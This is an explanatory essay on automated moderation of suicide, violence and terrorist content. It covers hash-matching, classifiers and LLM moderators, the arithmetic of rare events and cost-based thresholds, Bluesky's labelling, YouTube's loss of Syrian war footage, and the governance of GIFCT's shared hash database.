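# Extending automated moderation from harassment to suicide, violence and terrorism: what changes, who approves and who answers for errors

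## How automated moderation works and what changes with severe content

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages, images and videos an online service allows, and what to do about those that break its rules. Large services receive far more material than people could review, so they have handed much of the work to software. They first used it for spam, nudity and insults, where a mistake usually means someone loses one post. Social networks, schools and AI companies now use similar software to look for suicide risk, violent threats and terrorist propaganda, and some of these systems act without a person making the decision. A mistake in these areas can leave a person in danger without help, or send police to the home of someone who made a bad joke.

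Judging such an extension requires knowing what the company added to the software's tasks, who approved the change, what anyone checked first, and what happened afterwards. Understanding the answers requires knowing how the software works and some arithmetic about rare events, which is simple but runs against most people's intuition.

### From upload to appeal

When a user posts a video with a caption, the service often starts with hash-matching, which compares the video's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known banned files. A hash is a number that a program computes from a file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared hash database, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which find exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which also find files that look alike. A match shows that the video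 resembles a banned one, but not why the user posted it. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* therefore describes a match as a prompt for the company to review the video against its own rules.

New material has no fingerprint on file, so a system has to assess the content itself. The older tool is a classifier, a model that learns from examples labelled by people and scores how likely each new item is to break a given rule. The newer one is a large language model (LLM), a general text model that is given the written policy along with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual form. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy text and the content, sometimes with the account's name, biography, country and recent posts, and the model returns a probability that the content breaks the policy. A company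 can therefore extend an LLM to a new subject by adding a paragraph to the policy, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples. This also makes it easy to widen a system's job without much thought. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that written rules are only part of moderation, which also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values in each case.

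Either way the result is a number between 0 and 1, and the company picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts or sends the content to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent posts. Models also differ in which error they make more often. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of language models on the same 1,400 or so items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small models, well behind the best of 2026, but the trade-off between the two errors appeared across the whole range of models tested.

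Above the threshold, the system may remove the post, cover it with a warning, suspend the account, or queue the item for human review. Human review means that a person examines the item with the time, information and authority to overrule the system, so clicking "confirm" every few seconds does not qualify. Many designs use two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) models this arrangement, in which the software decides alone at the top and bottom of the scale and people decide the uncertain cases in the middle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) similarly separates easy cases from hard ones, and for the hard ones it has the LLM supply reasons that help a human moderator. The social network Bluesky works roughly this way. Its transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026) describes acting at once on some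 high-confidence signals and sending weaker ones to moderators.

The last step is the appeal. About 267,500 Bluesky users filed at least one in 2025, and a person reviewed every appeal. Appeals can reveal posts that were removed by mistake, but not suicidal messages that the software missed, because nobody files an appeal about those.

### Routine harassment and severe violations

Routine harassment means common insults, bullying and abusive language that a reader can usually judge from the message alone and that a service handles with removal, a warning or a short suspension. A severe violation is content that signals or promotes suicide, serious violence or terrorism, where a wrong decision can lead to a death, a loss of liberty or the loss of important evidence. The word "violation" fits suicide badly, because a person who writes about wanting to die may have broken no rule, and the purpose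 of finding the message is to help that person.

Some posts are hard to classify because they closely resemble harmful ones. One friend tells another "I'm going to kill you" after losing a game. A broadcaster posts a clip of an attack that contains the same frames as the attackers' own propaganda, so a perceptual hash may match both. A woman recovering from self-harm writes about her worst year in much the same words as someone still living through it, and removing her post would cut her off from the people answering it. The right decision in these cases depends mostly on facts outside the post, such as the friendship, the purpose of the clip and the woman's current state.

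Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages that had already passed through the filter on Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. Much of the harm they found was apparent only across a conversation. Threats were hard to distinguish from role-play, and a phrase such as "HELP IM DYING", which the study lists under self-harm, could as easily come from a player whose character is losing. To search the messages, the researchers grouped them into blocks of 50 lines and tried several LLMs. With the surrounding conversation included, the best one found 71% of the unsafe conversations in a hand-labelled sample of 2,000, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe.

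Dependence on context is one of several things that change with severity. There is also less time to respond. An insult can wait until Monday, but a person in crisis may not be able to. Errors do more harm in both directions, since a miss may end in a death and a false alarm may expose a frightened or merely sarcastic user to the authorities. The consequences also extend beyond the platform. A company may make a referral, meaning that it chooses to pass a user's details to police or emergency services. This may lead to a welfare check, in which police or emergency workers visit someone thought to be in danger. The company can't undo that visit the way it can restore a deleted post.

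Real cases are also rare, so there are few examples for training the detector or testing it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that at the image-sharing service Pinterest, a plain random sample may contain too few violations to measure anything reliably.

### How scope widens

A moderation system's scope is which kinds of content the company allows it to judge, which actions it may take, and whether a person must confirm those actions. The company can expand the scope in any one of these ways without changing the others.

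The most visible change is that automated tools cover new kinds of content. A classifier for insults starts to score threats as well, or a hash list built for one kind of banned file takes in another. In May 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommended that certain sites extend hash-matching to intimate images shared without consent (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026).

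A company can also keep detecting the same content but respond to it with a stronger action. A system that used to show a helpline number might now lock the account, or a score that used to hide a post might now trigger a referral. The model and its accuracy figures stay the same, but each false alarm does far more damage.

The third change removes the person who confirms the system's decisions. It is the hardest change to notice from outside because the written rules and penalties stay the same. Sometimes it happens gradually, as reviewers get less time for each item or see less of the conversation, until they approve nearly everything they receive even though a person is still deciding on paper.

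These changes compound one another. A system that shows a support message to people who may be suicidal covers a new type of content but takes only a mild action. If it also makes referrals automatically, the same model, with the same error rate, can send police to people's homes without human approval.

### What rarity does to accuracy

An invented example shows why a system's good record on harassment is weak evidence of how it will perform on suicide, violence and terrorism. Suppose a service checks 1,000,000 messages with a detector that few people would call bad. It has 95% recall, meaning that it flags 95% of real violations, and it wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages.

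If the base rate of harassment, meaning the share of all checked messages that are real violations, is 1 in 100, the million messages contain 10,000 cases. The detector flags 9,500 of them. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 innocent messages, or 9,900. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really break the rule, is 9,500 out of 19,400, or about 49%. A service might accept that if the penalty is a hidden comment and the user has a button to contest it.

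When the same detector is used to look for a danger that occurs once in 100,000 messages, only 10 of the million messages are real cases. The detector finds nine or ten of them, but it also flags 1% of the remaining 999,990, which is about 10,000 innocent messages. Precision falls to roughly 0.1%, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is realistic. In 2025, Bluesky's users wrote 1.41 billion posts and its moderators applied 15,860 "threat" labels, or about one for every 89,000 posts. Moderators surely missed many threats, which would make the true rate higher. But many of the labelled posts were violent fantasies about politicians, so threats that someone meant to carry out are rarer still.

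Dobi and colleagues report the same effect from practice. When 0.1% of what users see breaks a policy, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about as many false detections as true ones. They therefore tune their LLM's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. A low overall error rate can coexist with this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put wrongful removals below 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram. A rate of exactly 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items, and a figure for all content together doesn't measure precision within one rare category.

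Models keep getting better. An improved detector could still find 95% of real cases while wrongly flagging a hundred times fewer innocent messages, 0.01% of them, or one in ten thousand.

| What the detector looks for | Innocent messages flagged | Real cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, 1 in 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
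| Danger, 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Harassment, 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |
| Danger, 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

For harassment, the improvement nearly eliminates the problem. It also helps greatly with the rare danger, since a team of reviewers can handle 100 alarms but 10,000 might overwhelm it. But ten out of eleven danger alarms are still false, and a company that used the 99% result for harassment to justify automatic action on danger would be wrong that often. For even half the danger alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one innocent message in 100,000.

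A service could get part of the way to that figure by having a stronger model recheck whatever a weaker one flags. If the second model wrongly upholds 1% of the false alarms it receives, 10,000 become 100. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, which they probably won't, because the messages that fool the first tend to be ambiguous. Any model is also limited by what the text reveals, which may not include whether a teenager who types a threat has a weapon or means it. A system that reads the whole thread and the account's history can do better, but with some loss of privacy.

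People disagree too, which limits how accurate any model can look. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested 14 frontier models on 56 public comments, chosen to range from clear cases to ones that split human raters. The strongest model scored a comment that most raters called toxic higher than one that most did not about 90% of the time, and the weakest did so 84% of the time. The sample is tiny and covers only toxicity, which is at the routine end of the scale.

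### When acting is worth the risk

A system may be right to act even when its precision is low. If the action is mild and the danger is death, a thousand false alarms may be acceptable to save one life. The standard way to weigh false alarms against missed cases comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), and Yadav applies it to moderation.

Let *p* be the probability that a message really signals danger. Let *C_fn* be the cost of a false negative, a real case that the system leaves alone, and *C_fp* the cost of a false positive, an innocent message that the system acts on. Leaving the message alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C_fn*. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_fp*. Acting is the cheaper choice when the second figure is smaller than the first, and a line of algebra turns that into a threshold:

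*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and the system should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 0.167, the value in Yadav's main example. If a miss does 999 times as much harm, it drops to 0.001. Elkan points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

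Under the same formula, the system acts on a message exactly at the 0.1% threshold even though the message has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being innocent. In general, if a company judges one missed case to be as bad as a given number of false alarms, messages at the threshold will include that many false alarms for each real case. So the more seriously a company takes the danger, the more innocent people its system will flag, even when it works as designed.

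The threshold depends heavily on the action, because *C_fp* is the cost of taking a particular action against the wrong person. If a missed suicidal crisis is assigned a cost of 10,000 units, and showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it a cost of 1, the threshold for showing the number is 0.01%. If sending police to the wrong home is assigned a cost of 1,000, the threshold for sending them is about 9%. These numbers are invented and open to dispute, but the two thresholds would be far apart under any plausible values. The detector in the first half of the table, with about 1,050 false flags for each correct one, easily meets the threshold for a helpline message but falls far short of the one for a police visit. A company that attaches a stronger action to an old score and keeps the old threshold has made a mistake that a simple calculation would reveal.

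The short formula assumes that a correct decision has no cost and that acting prevents all of the harm. Elkan's full version subtracts the cost of each correct decision from the cost of the error it replaces. An intervention that often fails to help, or that hurts the people it is meant for, therefore needs a higher probability to justify it.

Human review is a third option. Yadav assigns it a fixed cost, *C_h*, and compares it with leaving the message alone and removing it automatically. If a miss costs 5, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, leaving the message alone has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 0.1, review when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, and automatic removal when *p* is above 0.5. The range for review widens when both errors are much more costly than a review. If a miss costs 1,000, a wrongful referral 100 and a review 1, review has the lowest expected cost when *p* is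 between 0.001 and 0.99, so nearly every case that deserves attention should go to a human reviewer.

This is the best argument for keeping a person involved in decisions about severe content, but its weakness is the assumption that reviewers decide correctly and immediately. Reviewers make mistakes, and more of them under a heavy workload. Delay is also harmful when someone is in danger, and if the queue is long enough, a quick automatic helpline message may do more good than a careful decision the next day.

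All these calculations also require *p* to be a true probability, and a model's score often isn't one. When Yadav's cheap commercial model gave comments a toxicity score of 0.97, on average only 49% of human raters agreed that they were toxic. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. A correction with one fitted number per model cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any of the models' decisions.

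Rarity makes this worse because developers often train or test on sets that are half harmful, since real traffic contains very few harmful examples. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, provided that only the base rate has changed. A score of 95% on a half-harmful set means odds of 19 to 1. At a real rate of 1 in 100,000, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Even a score of 99.9% becomes about 1%.

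The share of harmful content in the traffic can also change which model is best. If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, Hu's error rates give Gemma-2-9B the lowest weighted error of the five models in the main ranking on the half-harmful test set. It misses 7.5% of harm and flags 27% of harmless items. If only 1% of the traffic is harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error, less than half of Gemma's per item, even though it misses more than half of the harm. Few people would want to use that model to detect suicidal messages. The calculation favors it only because five false alarms is far too low a weight for a miss that could mean a death, so a company that reuses its weights from harassment may end up with the wrong model as well as the wrong threshold.

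The messages a model is unsure about are not necessarily the ones people should review. Yadav compared a model's confidence with disagreement among human raters across 142,658 comments and found essentially no relation. The model was often most certain about sarcastic and coded remarks that divided the raters. A review queue containing only low-confidence items would therefore leave out many jokes and much satire, where a human reader helps most. Asking the model several narrower questions about each comment and counting the borderline answers identified disputed comments much better, but that advantage disappeared on a second dataset built around hate speech.

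### Software and people on Bluesky

Companies seldom publish which moderation decisions their software makes alone. Bluesky is a partial exception because it releases its moderation labels as a public stream. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels for 2025, matched 10.7 million of them to posts, and calculated the labelling delay, the time between a post and its label. They reasoned that labels applied in large numbers within seconds come from software, and that labels that take hours or days probably wait for human review.

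The delays fall into clearly separate groups, and Bluesky's own figures for the share of each label that moderators apply by hand mostly support the inference. The researchers also judged a sample of about 111 posts per label themselves to measure precision.

| Label | Median delay | Share applied by hand | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 3% | 0.80 |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 8% | 0.92 |
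| Rude | 8.4 days | 100% | 0.51 |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 100% | 0.89 |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 100% | 0.67 |

Whether Bluesky labels a post automatically depends on the post's medium rather than the severity of its content. Software applies most of the labels for self-harm, a severe category, while people apply all of the labels for rudeness, a routine one. Only 223 of the 10,187 self-harm posts were text alone, compared with about 85% of the posts with a threat label and 91% of those with a rude label. Bluesky sends every image and video to an outside company, Hive, whose classifier scores it for things like nudity, blood and visible self-injury. This software mostly does not check for text-only posts in which users say they want to die. By default, the automatic self-harm label only puts a warning in front of the post.

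The median delay of nearly eleven days for labeling threats is a poor measure of how Bluesky handles emergencies, although a label that late can't prevent anything. Outright removals had a median delay of 8.5 hours, and Bluesky's stated policy is to act immediately on death threats whatever the account's history. The delay for threats also includes the time before anyone reports a post, and Bluesky began 2025 with a large backlog. A long delay can also come from appeals. Labels for sexual artwork took a median of 10.8 days, although Bluesky lists none of them as manual. An earlier company report explains that the label mostly went onto drawings after their authors appealed against a wrong automatic one.

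The precision figures also need to be read with care. Overall, the researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels in their sample, but they saw each post alone, and nearly all the rude posts were replies. Moderators who could see the whole thread may have had good reasons for labels the researchers disagreed with. Some errors, however, were clearly the software's. It mistook body art for self-injury, and it applied the self-harm label to posts that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of that history.

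Recall was much worse. The researchers judged 27 of 1,000 random posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, or 22%. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 11% and 41%. All six had been labelled automatically. None of the 17 unsafe posts that human moderators were responsible for had a label, presumably because moderators look mainly at what users report.

To find out why automated labelling misses images, the researchers took 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They then ran the unlabelled posts through Hive and applied the rules that Bluesky published in 2024, which may have changed since. Among the posts that neither Bluesky nor the rules had flagged, they judged 36 unsafe. For 14 of these, no rule covered what the classifier had detected. The other 22 had scored just below a rule's threshold. The self-harm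 rule applies only at scores of 0.96 or above, and the posts that narrowly missed it typically fell about 0.2 short. A warning screen over an innocent picture does its author little harm, so the cost rule would set the threshold far below 0.96, if Hive's scores behave like true probabilities. The case for lowering the threshold would be far weaker if a company ever tied the same score to a referral.

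## Terrorist content: YouTube's classifier and the shared database of banned files

Terrorist propaganda was among the first severe content that large platforms used software to moderate. Supporters of the armed group Islamic State (ISIS) were reposting its videos faster than staff could remove them, so platforms used both of the tools described above. YouTube built a classifier to find new extremist videos, and several companies pooled their hashes of known ones so that each could find files another had already banned.

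### YouTube's classifier

YouTube announced in August 2017 that it was using machine learning to identify and remove violent extremist videos. Until then, platforms had relied mostly on users and outside experts to flag such material and on moderators to judge it. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, wrote in December 2017 that staff had reviewed nearly two million videos by hand since June, and that their decisions had helped train the software to recognise similar ones. She also reported that software had flagged 98% of the videos YouTube was removing for violent extremism, and that nearly 70% of such content came down within eight hours of upload.

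These figures describe speed and workload. The 98% is the share of removed videos that software found first, which is neither precision nor recall. A classifier that wrongly flagged half the war reporting on the site could have the same percentage. Mark Zuckerberg gave US senators the same kind of figure in 2018, when he said AI had flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, according to EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

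YouTube said it widened what its software looked for but still left removal decisions to people. According to *Video Unavailable*, a September 2020 Human Rights Watch report on lost evidence of war crimes, the company said it removed flagged extremist videos only after a person had checked them. On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that, because of the pandemic, automated systems would start removing some content without that check.

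From January to March 2020 YouTube removed 6.1 million videos, about 257,000 of them for promoting violence or violent extremism. Software flagged 93% of all the removed videos, and about half of those came down before anyone had watched them. Such early removal is a success for recruitment films, but it also means that nobody outside the company has a chance to save a copy of a witness's recording of a massacre.

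### The footage from Syria

Journalists, medics and rescue workers in Syria posted much of their wartime footage on YouTube. The Syrian Archive, a project of the nonprofit Mnemonic, copied these videos and later checked which originals were still online. Human Rights Watch made a similar check in April 2020 of the posts its own reports had cited as evidence of abuses.

| Collection | Items checked | No longer online |
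|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 (21%) |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 (12%) |
| Yemeni Archive (also Mnemonic), YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 (14%) |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 (8%) |
| Posts cited by Human Rights Watch | 5,396 | 619 (11%) |

The counts don't show how many of these items the platforms removed. People also delete their own posts or make them private, and the error messages rarely reveal which happened. The US-led coalition against ISIS, for example, began taking down all its own airstrike videos in January 2017.

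Still, Syrian videos disappeared from YouTube at nearly twice the rate of Syrian tweets, a difference of nine percentage points, or roughly 157,000 videos. Twitter told Human Rights Watch that it did not remove accounts based on content analysis alone, because the technology was not accurate enough. Some of the difference may come from older uploads or from frightened people deleting what they had filmed, so it hints at the classifier's effect but does not measure it.

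Human review doesn't seem to have given much protection. If YouTube's account is right, people approved any removals for extremism that contributed to these losses before March 2020. A moderator who has seen hundreds of execution videos may well mistake another for propaganda if they know nothing about the channel that posted it.

Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, found an unusually clear YouTube video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians. The video had been online for several years when Waters sent a colleague the link. By the next day it was gone. Waters wondered whether their viewing had triggered an algorithm, but never got an explanation or a copy from YouTube. A year later a copy turned up in the Yemeni Archive.

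Human Rights Watch knew of at least one case in which YouTube restored content, two years after removing it. When groups asked platforms for removed material, the platforms either reconsidered and reposted it or said the law forbade them to share it. In May 2020, Human Rights Watch sent Facebook, Twitter and Google the links to its own missing items and asked for archival access. Google had not answered by the time the report came out.

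Mnemonic still has copies of the 361,061 Syrian videos, but nobody can count the footage that disappeared before anyone copied it.

In the same months, Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda. It restored 22,900 after users appealed and another 199,200 without any appeal, so appeals accounted for only about one restoration in ten. A company that relied on appeals to find its mistakes in this category would miss most of them.

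### Propaganda, news and evidence

In May 2012 a Syrian armed group executed seven captured government soldiers in Idlib, and someone filmed it. The New York Times published the video in September 2013. Swedish authorities later found it while investigating an asylum seeker, Haisam Omar Sakhanh, for lying on an application, and saw him taking part in the killings. A Swedish court sentenced him to life in prison in 2017. The same video served as news and as court evidence, and it would have been propaganda if an admirer of the killers had posted it.

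A video posted as propaganda can be the best evidence against the people who made it. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. A platform that removed those videos would have applied its rules correctly. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in which videos or photos shared on social media helped convict people linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria.

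The frames may be identical in all three uses, so neither a hash nor a classifier that relies mostly on the images can distinguish the uses.

### From a UN list to attackers' manifestos

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in December 2016 to build a shared database of hashes, and founded GIFCT the following year. Countries have not agreed on a definition of terrorism, so the companies looked for a rule they could all accept. According to GIFCT (2021), a member could enter an image or video only if it had removed the file as terrorist content and the file came from an organization on the UN Security Council's sanctions list.

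This was narrow and fairly easy to check, but lopsided. Nearly all the entries concerned ISIS, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and other listed groups. A white supremacist who acted alone belonged to no listed group, so nothing the attacker filmed or wrote could be added to the database.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. GIFCT made an exception by creating a separate "crisis bank" in the database for the attacker's material. In April it turned the exception into a procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, with four conditions: a real attack had taken place, someone had recorded or livestreamed it, the footage showed murder or attempted murder, and the footage was spreading on members' services or so widely elsewhere that its spread to them looked inevitable. Of more than 100 potential cases by mid-2021, GIFCT had activated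 the protocol for only two, the attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona.

The database still took only images and video, while attackers' manifestos usually circulate as PDF files. GIFCT argued for adding them on the grounds that one attacker's writing inspires the next. The Christchurch gunman cited Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and the man who killed 23 people in El Paso later in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto.

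In July 2021 GIFCT announced three additions to the shared database: attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications, and hashed web links to terrorist content that Tech Against Terrorism, a separate organization, had flagged to the companies hosting it. Tech Against Terrorism's list of groups also included far-right organizations that the US, British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand government had designated as terrorist.

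Going by the latest detailed figures, the manifestos and publications seem to have changed the database less than one would expect from the debate about them. At the end of 2024, GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, of which only about 200 were texts related to PDFs. The rules changed more, because members no longer had to tie an entry to a listed group and could instead label it by the behaviour it showed or the attack it came from.

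About 91% of the hashes had a behaviour label, and 76% of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts. GIFCT's 2021 definition of glorification covers content that praises, condones or celebrates an attack afterwards. Deciding whether a file does this usually requires knowing what the person who posted it meant, so most of the database depends on judgments that are the hardest to make from the file alone.

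### How one wrong entry spreads

PDQ, the main algorithm behind the image hashes, converts a picture to grey and shrinks it to a standard size. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the result as a string of 256 ones and zeros. Slightly different versions of a picture produce strings that differ in only a few places. A service counts two pictures as a match if the number of differing places, called the Hamming distance, is small enough. A related method covers video.

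Hash matching largely avoids the problem that classifiers are unreliable when the content they look for is rare. If two files have nearly the same hash, they almost certainly look alike, however uncommon the file is. But the accuracy of the result then depends on whether the company that added the file to the database judged it correctly.

If a moderator at one company mistakes a rescue worker's film of a bombing for ISIS propaganda and enters its hash in the shared database, every member that uses that entry will get a match when the rescue worker, a newspaper or a human rights archive uploads the film. A classifier's mistake affects only the company that runs it, and another company's classifier may well get the same video right. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about the Colombian police to its own internal bank of banned images. If one in a thousand of the distinct items in GIFCT's database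 were wrong, that would be about 400 images and videos.

GIFCT emphasizes that a new hash triggers no automatic action on any other service, since each member applies its own policies to the matches. What members do in practice is less clear. Human Rights Watch thought that small companies probably remove matches automatically because they can't afford to review them. But people who knew small companies' procedures told Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) that these companies often had no automated tools and so reviewed content by hand. GIFCT commissioned that study, *Human Rights Assessment*, from the consultancy BSR.

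Correcting an entry is difficult. A user who wins an appeal gets the video back on one service, but the hash stays in the database. At the time of BSR's study, only the company that had contributed a hash could remove it. Other members can record disagreement, but at the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of that feedback was agreement, which may mean that the entries are good or that members seldom comment on bad ones.

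Outsiders can't easily check what a hash refers to, because GIFCT stores only the hashes, not the files. Privacy rules may also require the company that contributed a hash to delete the original file after a while. Tech Against Terrorism keeps the originals for its own, smaller hash list in an archive of 53,990 files, so its reviewers can look at the file behind a hash.

### Speed against evidence

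Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. No team of moderators could have judged that many copies one at a time, but the upload filter still missed roughly 300,000. Human Rights Watch points out that an edited copy, such as one that has been shortened or sped up, can escape a hash filter, so each new version may need its own entry. Based on the shares that GIFCT published for the end of 2024, the Christchurch label alone covered about 90,000 hashes.

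The argument for speed is very strong for footage like this. The attacker broadcasts the killing so that others will spread it, and each hour's delay produces copies that no company can recall. Mistakenly blocking a news programme's clip for a few hours does much less harm. Under the rule in the previous section, a company should act automatically and accept some errors.

The argument for fast removal is much weaker for the war footage. YouTube had good reason to act within hours on a new ISIS film, but a Syrian video from 2013 that a newly trained classifier has just flagged has been on the site for years and is not going to spread out of control in the next hour. A company could let it wait a week for a reviewer who reads Arabic and can look into the channel.

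A platform can also remove a video quickly and keep it as evidence, because it can hide the video from the public without erasing it from its servers. Human Rights Watch asked platforms to store what they remove where investigators can reach it, and did not ask them to leave incitement online.

The obstacles to that are mostly legal. National police can use a warrant to compel a company to hand over content, but the International Criminal Court and UN investigators have no such power. According to BSR's study, US law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days, although Human Rights Watch knew of posts that Facebook had kept much longer. In June 2020 Gambia, which was bringing a genocide case against Myanmar, asked a US court to make Facebook disclose posts by Myanmar officials that the company had taken down. Facebook objected that the US Stored Communications Act forbids providers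 from disclosing users' communications. That August, Facebook announced that it had lawfully given preserved data to the UN's investigators for Myanmar.

American rules on child sexual abuse images offer a partial model for storing removed terrorist content. Companies must take the images down, send copies to a national centre that may hold them indefinitely, and keep the images themselves for a year. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended that period from 90 days. The EU's terrorist content regulation, still in draft in 2020, was likely to require companies to store removed content for six months. BSR recommended that GIFCT bring governments, companies and civil society together to work out a legal exemption for companies that store possible evidence. Few of its interviewees wanted GIFCT to hold the archive itself, and some feared that a central store of terrorist videos would attract attackers.

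Within a year, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, Human Rights Watch repeated the request jointly with Access Now, Amnesty International USA and Mnemonic in *Human Rights Groups Call on Social Media Platforms to Preserve Evidence* (2021).

But a closed archive would not replace public access. In April 2015 a channel linked to the Houthis, the armed group that controls northern Yemen, posted a silent video of objects drifting down on parachutes and exploding. Human Rights Watch matched the landscape to satellite images and the parachutes to a manufacturer's films, and showed that someone had used American-made cluster bombs in an inhabited area. Partly because of this evidence, the US suspended new deliveries of the weapon to Saudi Arabia in 2016. Investigators often learn of an attack by coming across the footage. If software had removed this video at upload, they would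 not have known to ask an archive for it.

### A company decision and a published consultation

YouTube decided on its own to use a classifier on extremist videos. The people who depended on the footage had no formal part in the decision, and YouTube told the public when the system was already going into use. Three years later, Human Rights Watch still found little public information about the criteria platforms used to judge extremist content.

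GIFCT's 2021 expansion was much more open. GIFCT (2021) announced the process in February, before settling on any new categories. It interviewed every member company about what was technically feasible and received more than a dozen proposals from outside experts. It published the proposals it selected, which came from universities, research institutes, a Muslim advocacy network and others. BSR consulted the member companies and about 40 other people and organizations, including victims of terrorism and people whose legitimate posts had been wrongly restricted.

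Rights advocates did not all agree on what the database should cover. In July 2020, 16 civil society organizations wrote to GIFCT's director, Nicholas Rasmussen, objecting to the database's growing scope and to government involvement, in a letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2020). BSR also worried about overreach, but it considered the original list discriminatory because the list concentrated on Muslims and largely missed far-right violence. Treating groups more equally meant banning more material, so GIFCT added only a few categories that it could define tightly and left open whether it should ever keep its own list of extremist organizations.

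BSR's Allison-Hope and colleagues also recommended that a person approve each hash before it enters the database, ideally two people with a senior colleague signing off. They said governments should never add hashes directly, and any entry a government suggested should be labelled as such. The team also proposed an automatic hold on entries that several members dispute, an appeals process at every company using the database, and yearly outside reviews. They wanted definitions based on behaviour instead of membership in a group, and GIFCT moved roughly in that direction.

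Rasmussen (2021) replied that GIFCT's membership guidelines already emphasized the need for an adequate appeals process. In 2024 researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium, led a review of the entry criteria, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* promised changes through 2025. BSR had also suggested that GIFCT consider sharing control with people from outside the industry. The board has since grown beyond the founding companies, and GIFCT's *2025* (2025) presents this as following BSR's advice. However, the new board members for 2026, Discord and Twitch, are also companies.

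The companies did consult others, but they kept the decision. The consultation dealt mainly with what should be added to the database in future, and much less with whether the existing entries were right. Almost everyone BSR spoke to wanted an outside review of those entries, but nobody had settled how to review a database that does not store the content itself. The most consequential expansion, from listed groups to any livestreamed attacker, had been made during the emergency of March 2019. That was defensible while the video was spreading, but it meant that the main public debate came two years after the change.

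### Detection in 2026

Platforms have not returned to their 2017 arrangements. In 2020, EFF argued that pandemic-era automation should be temporary, but it now calls automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. It cites a 2025 joint declaration in which UN and regional free-expression experts warned that AI moderation can lead to over-removal and discrimination.

Platforms still rely on hashes to find extremist material, with GIFCT as the clearing house, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). GIFCT's membership has grown to nearly 40 companies. Its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven that joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. GIFCT activated its incident procedures 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024. It did so again in May 2026 after an attack in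 San Diego, according to a notice carried by the feed service follow.it.

Hashes don't help detect new material, though. The 43 safety specialists in Kelley and colleagues' workshops expected generative AI to help attackers first, by making new propaganda quick and cheap to produce, and to strengthen detection later. That makes systems that can assess unfamiliar content, as YouTube's classifier did in 2017, more important.

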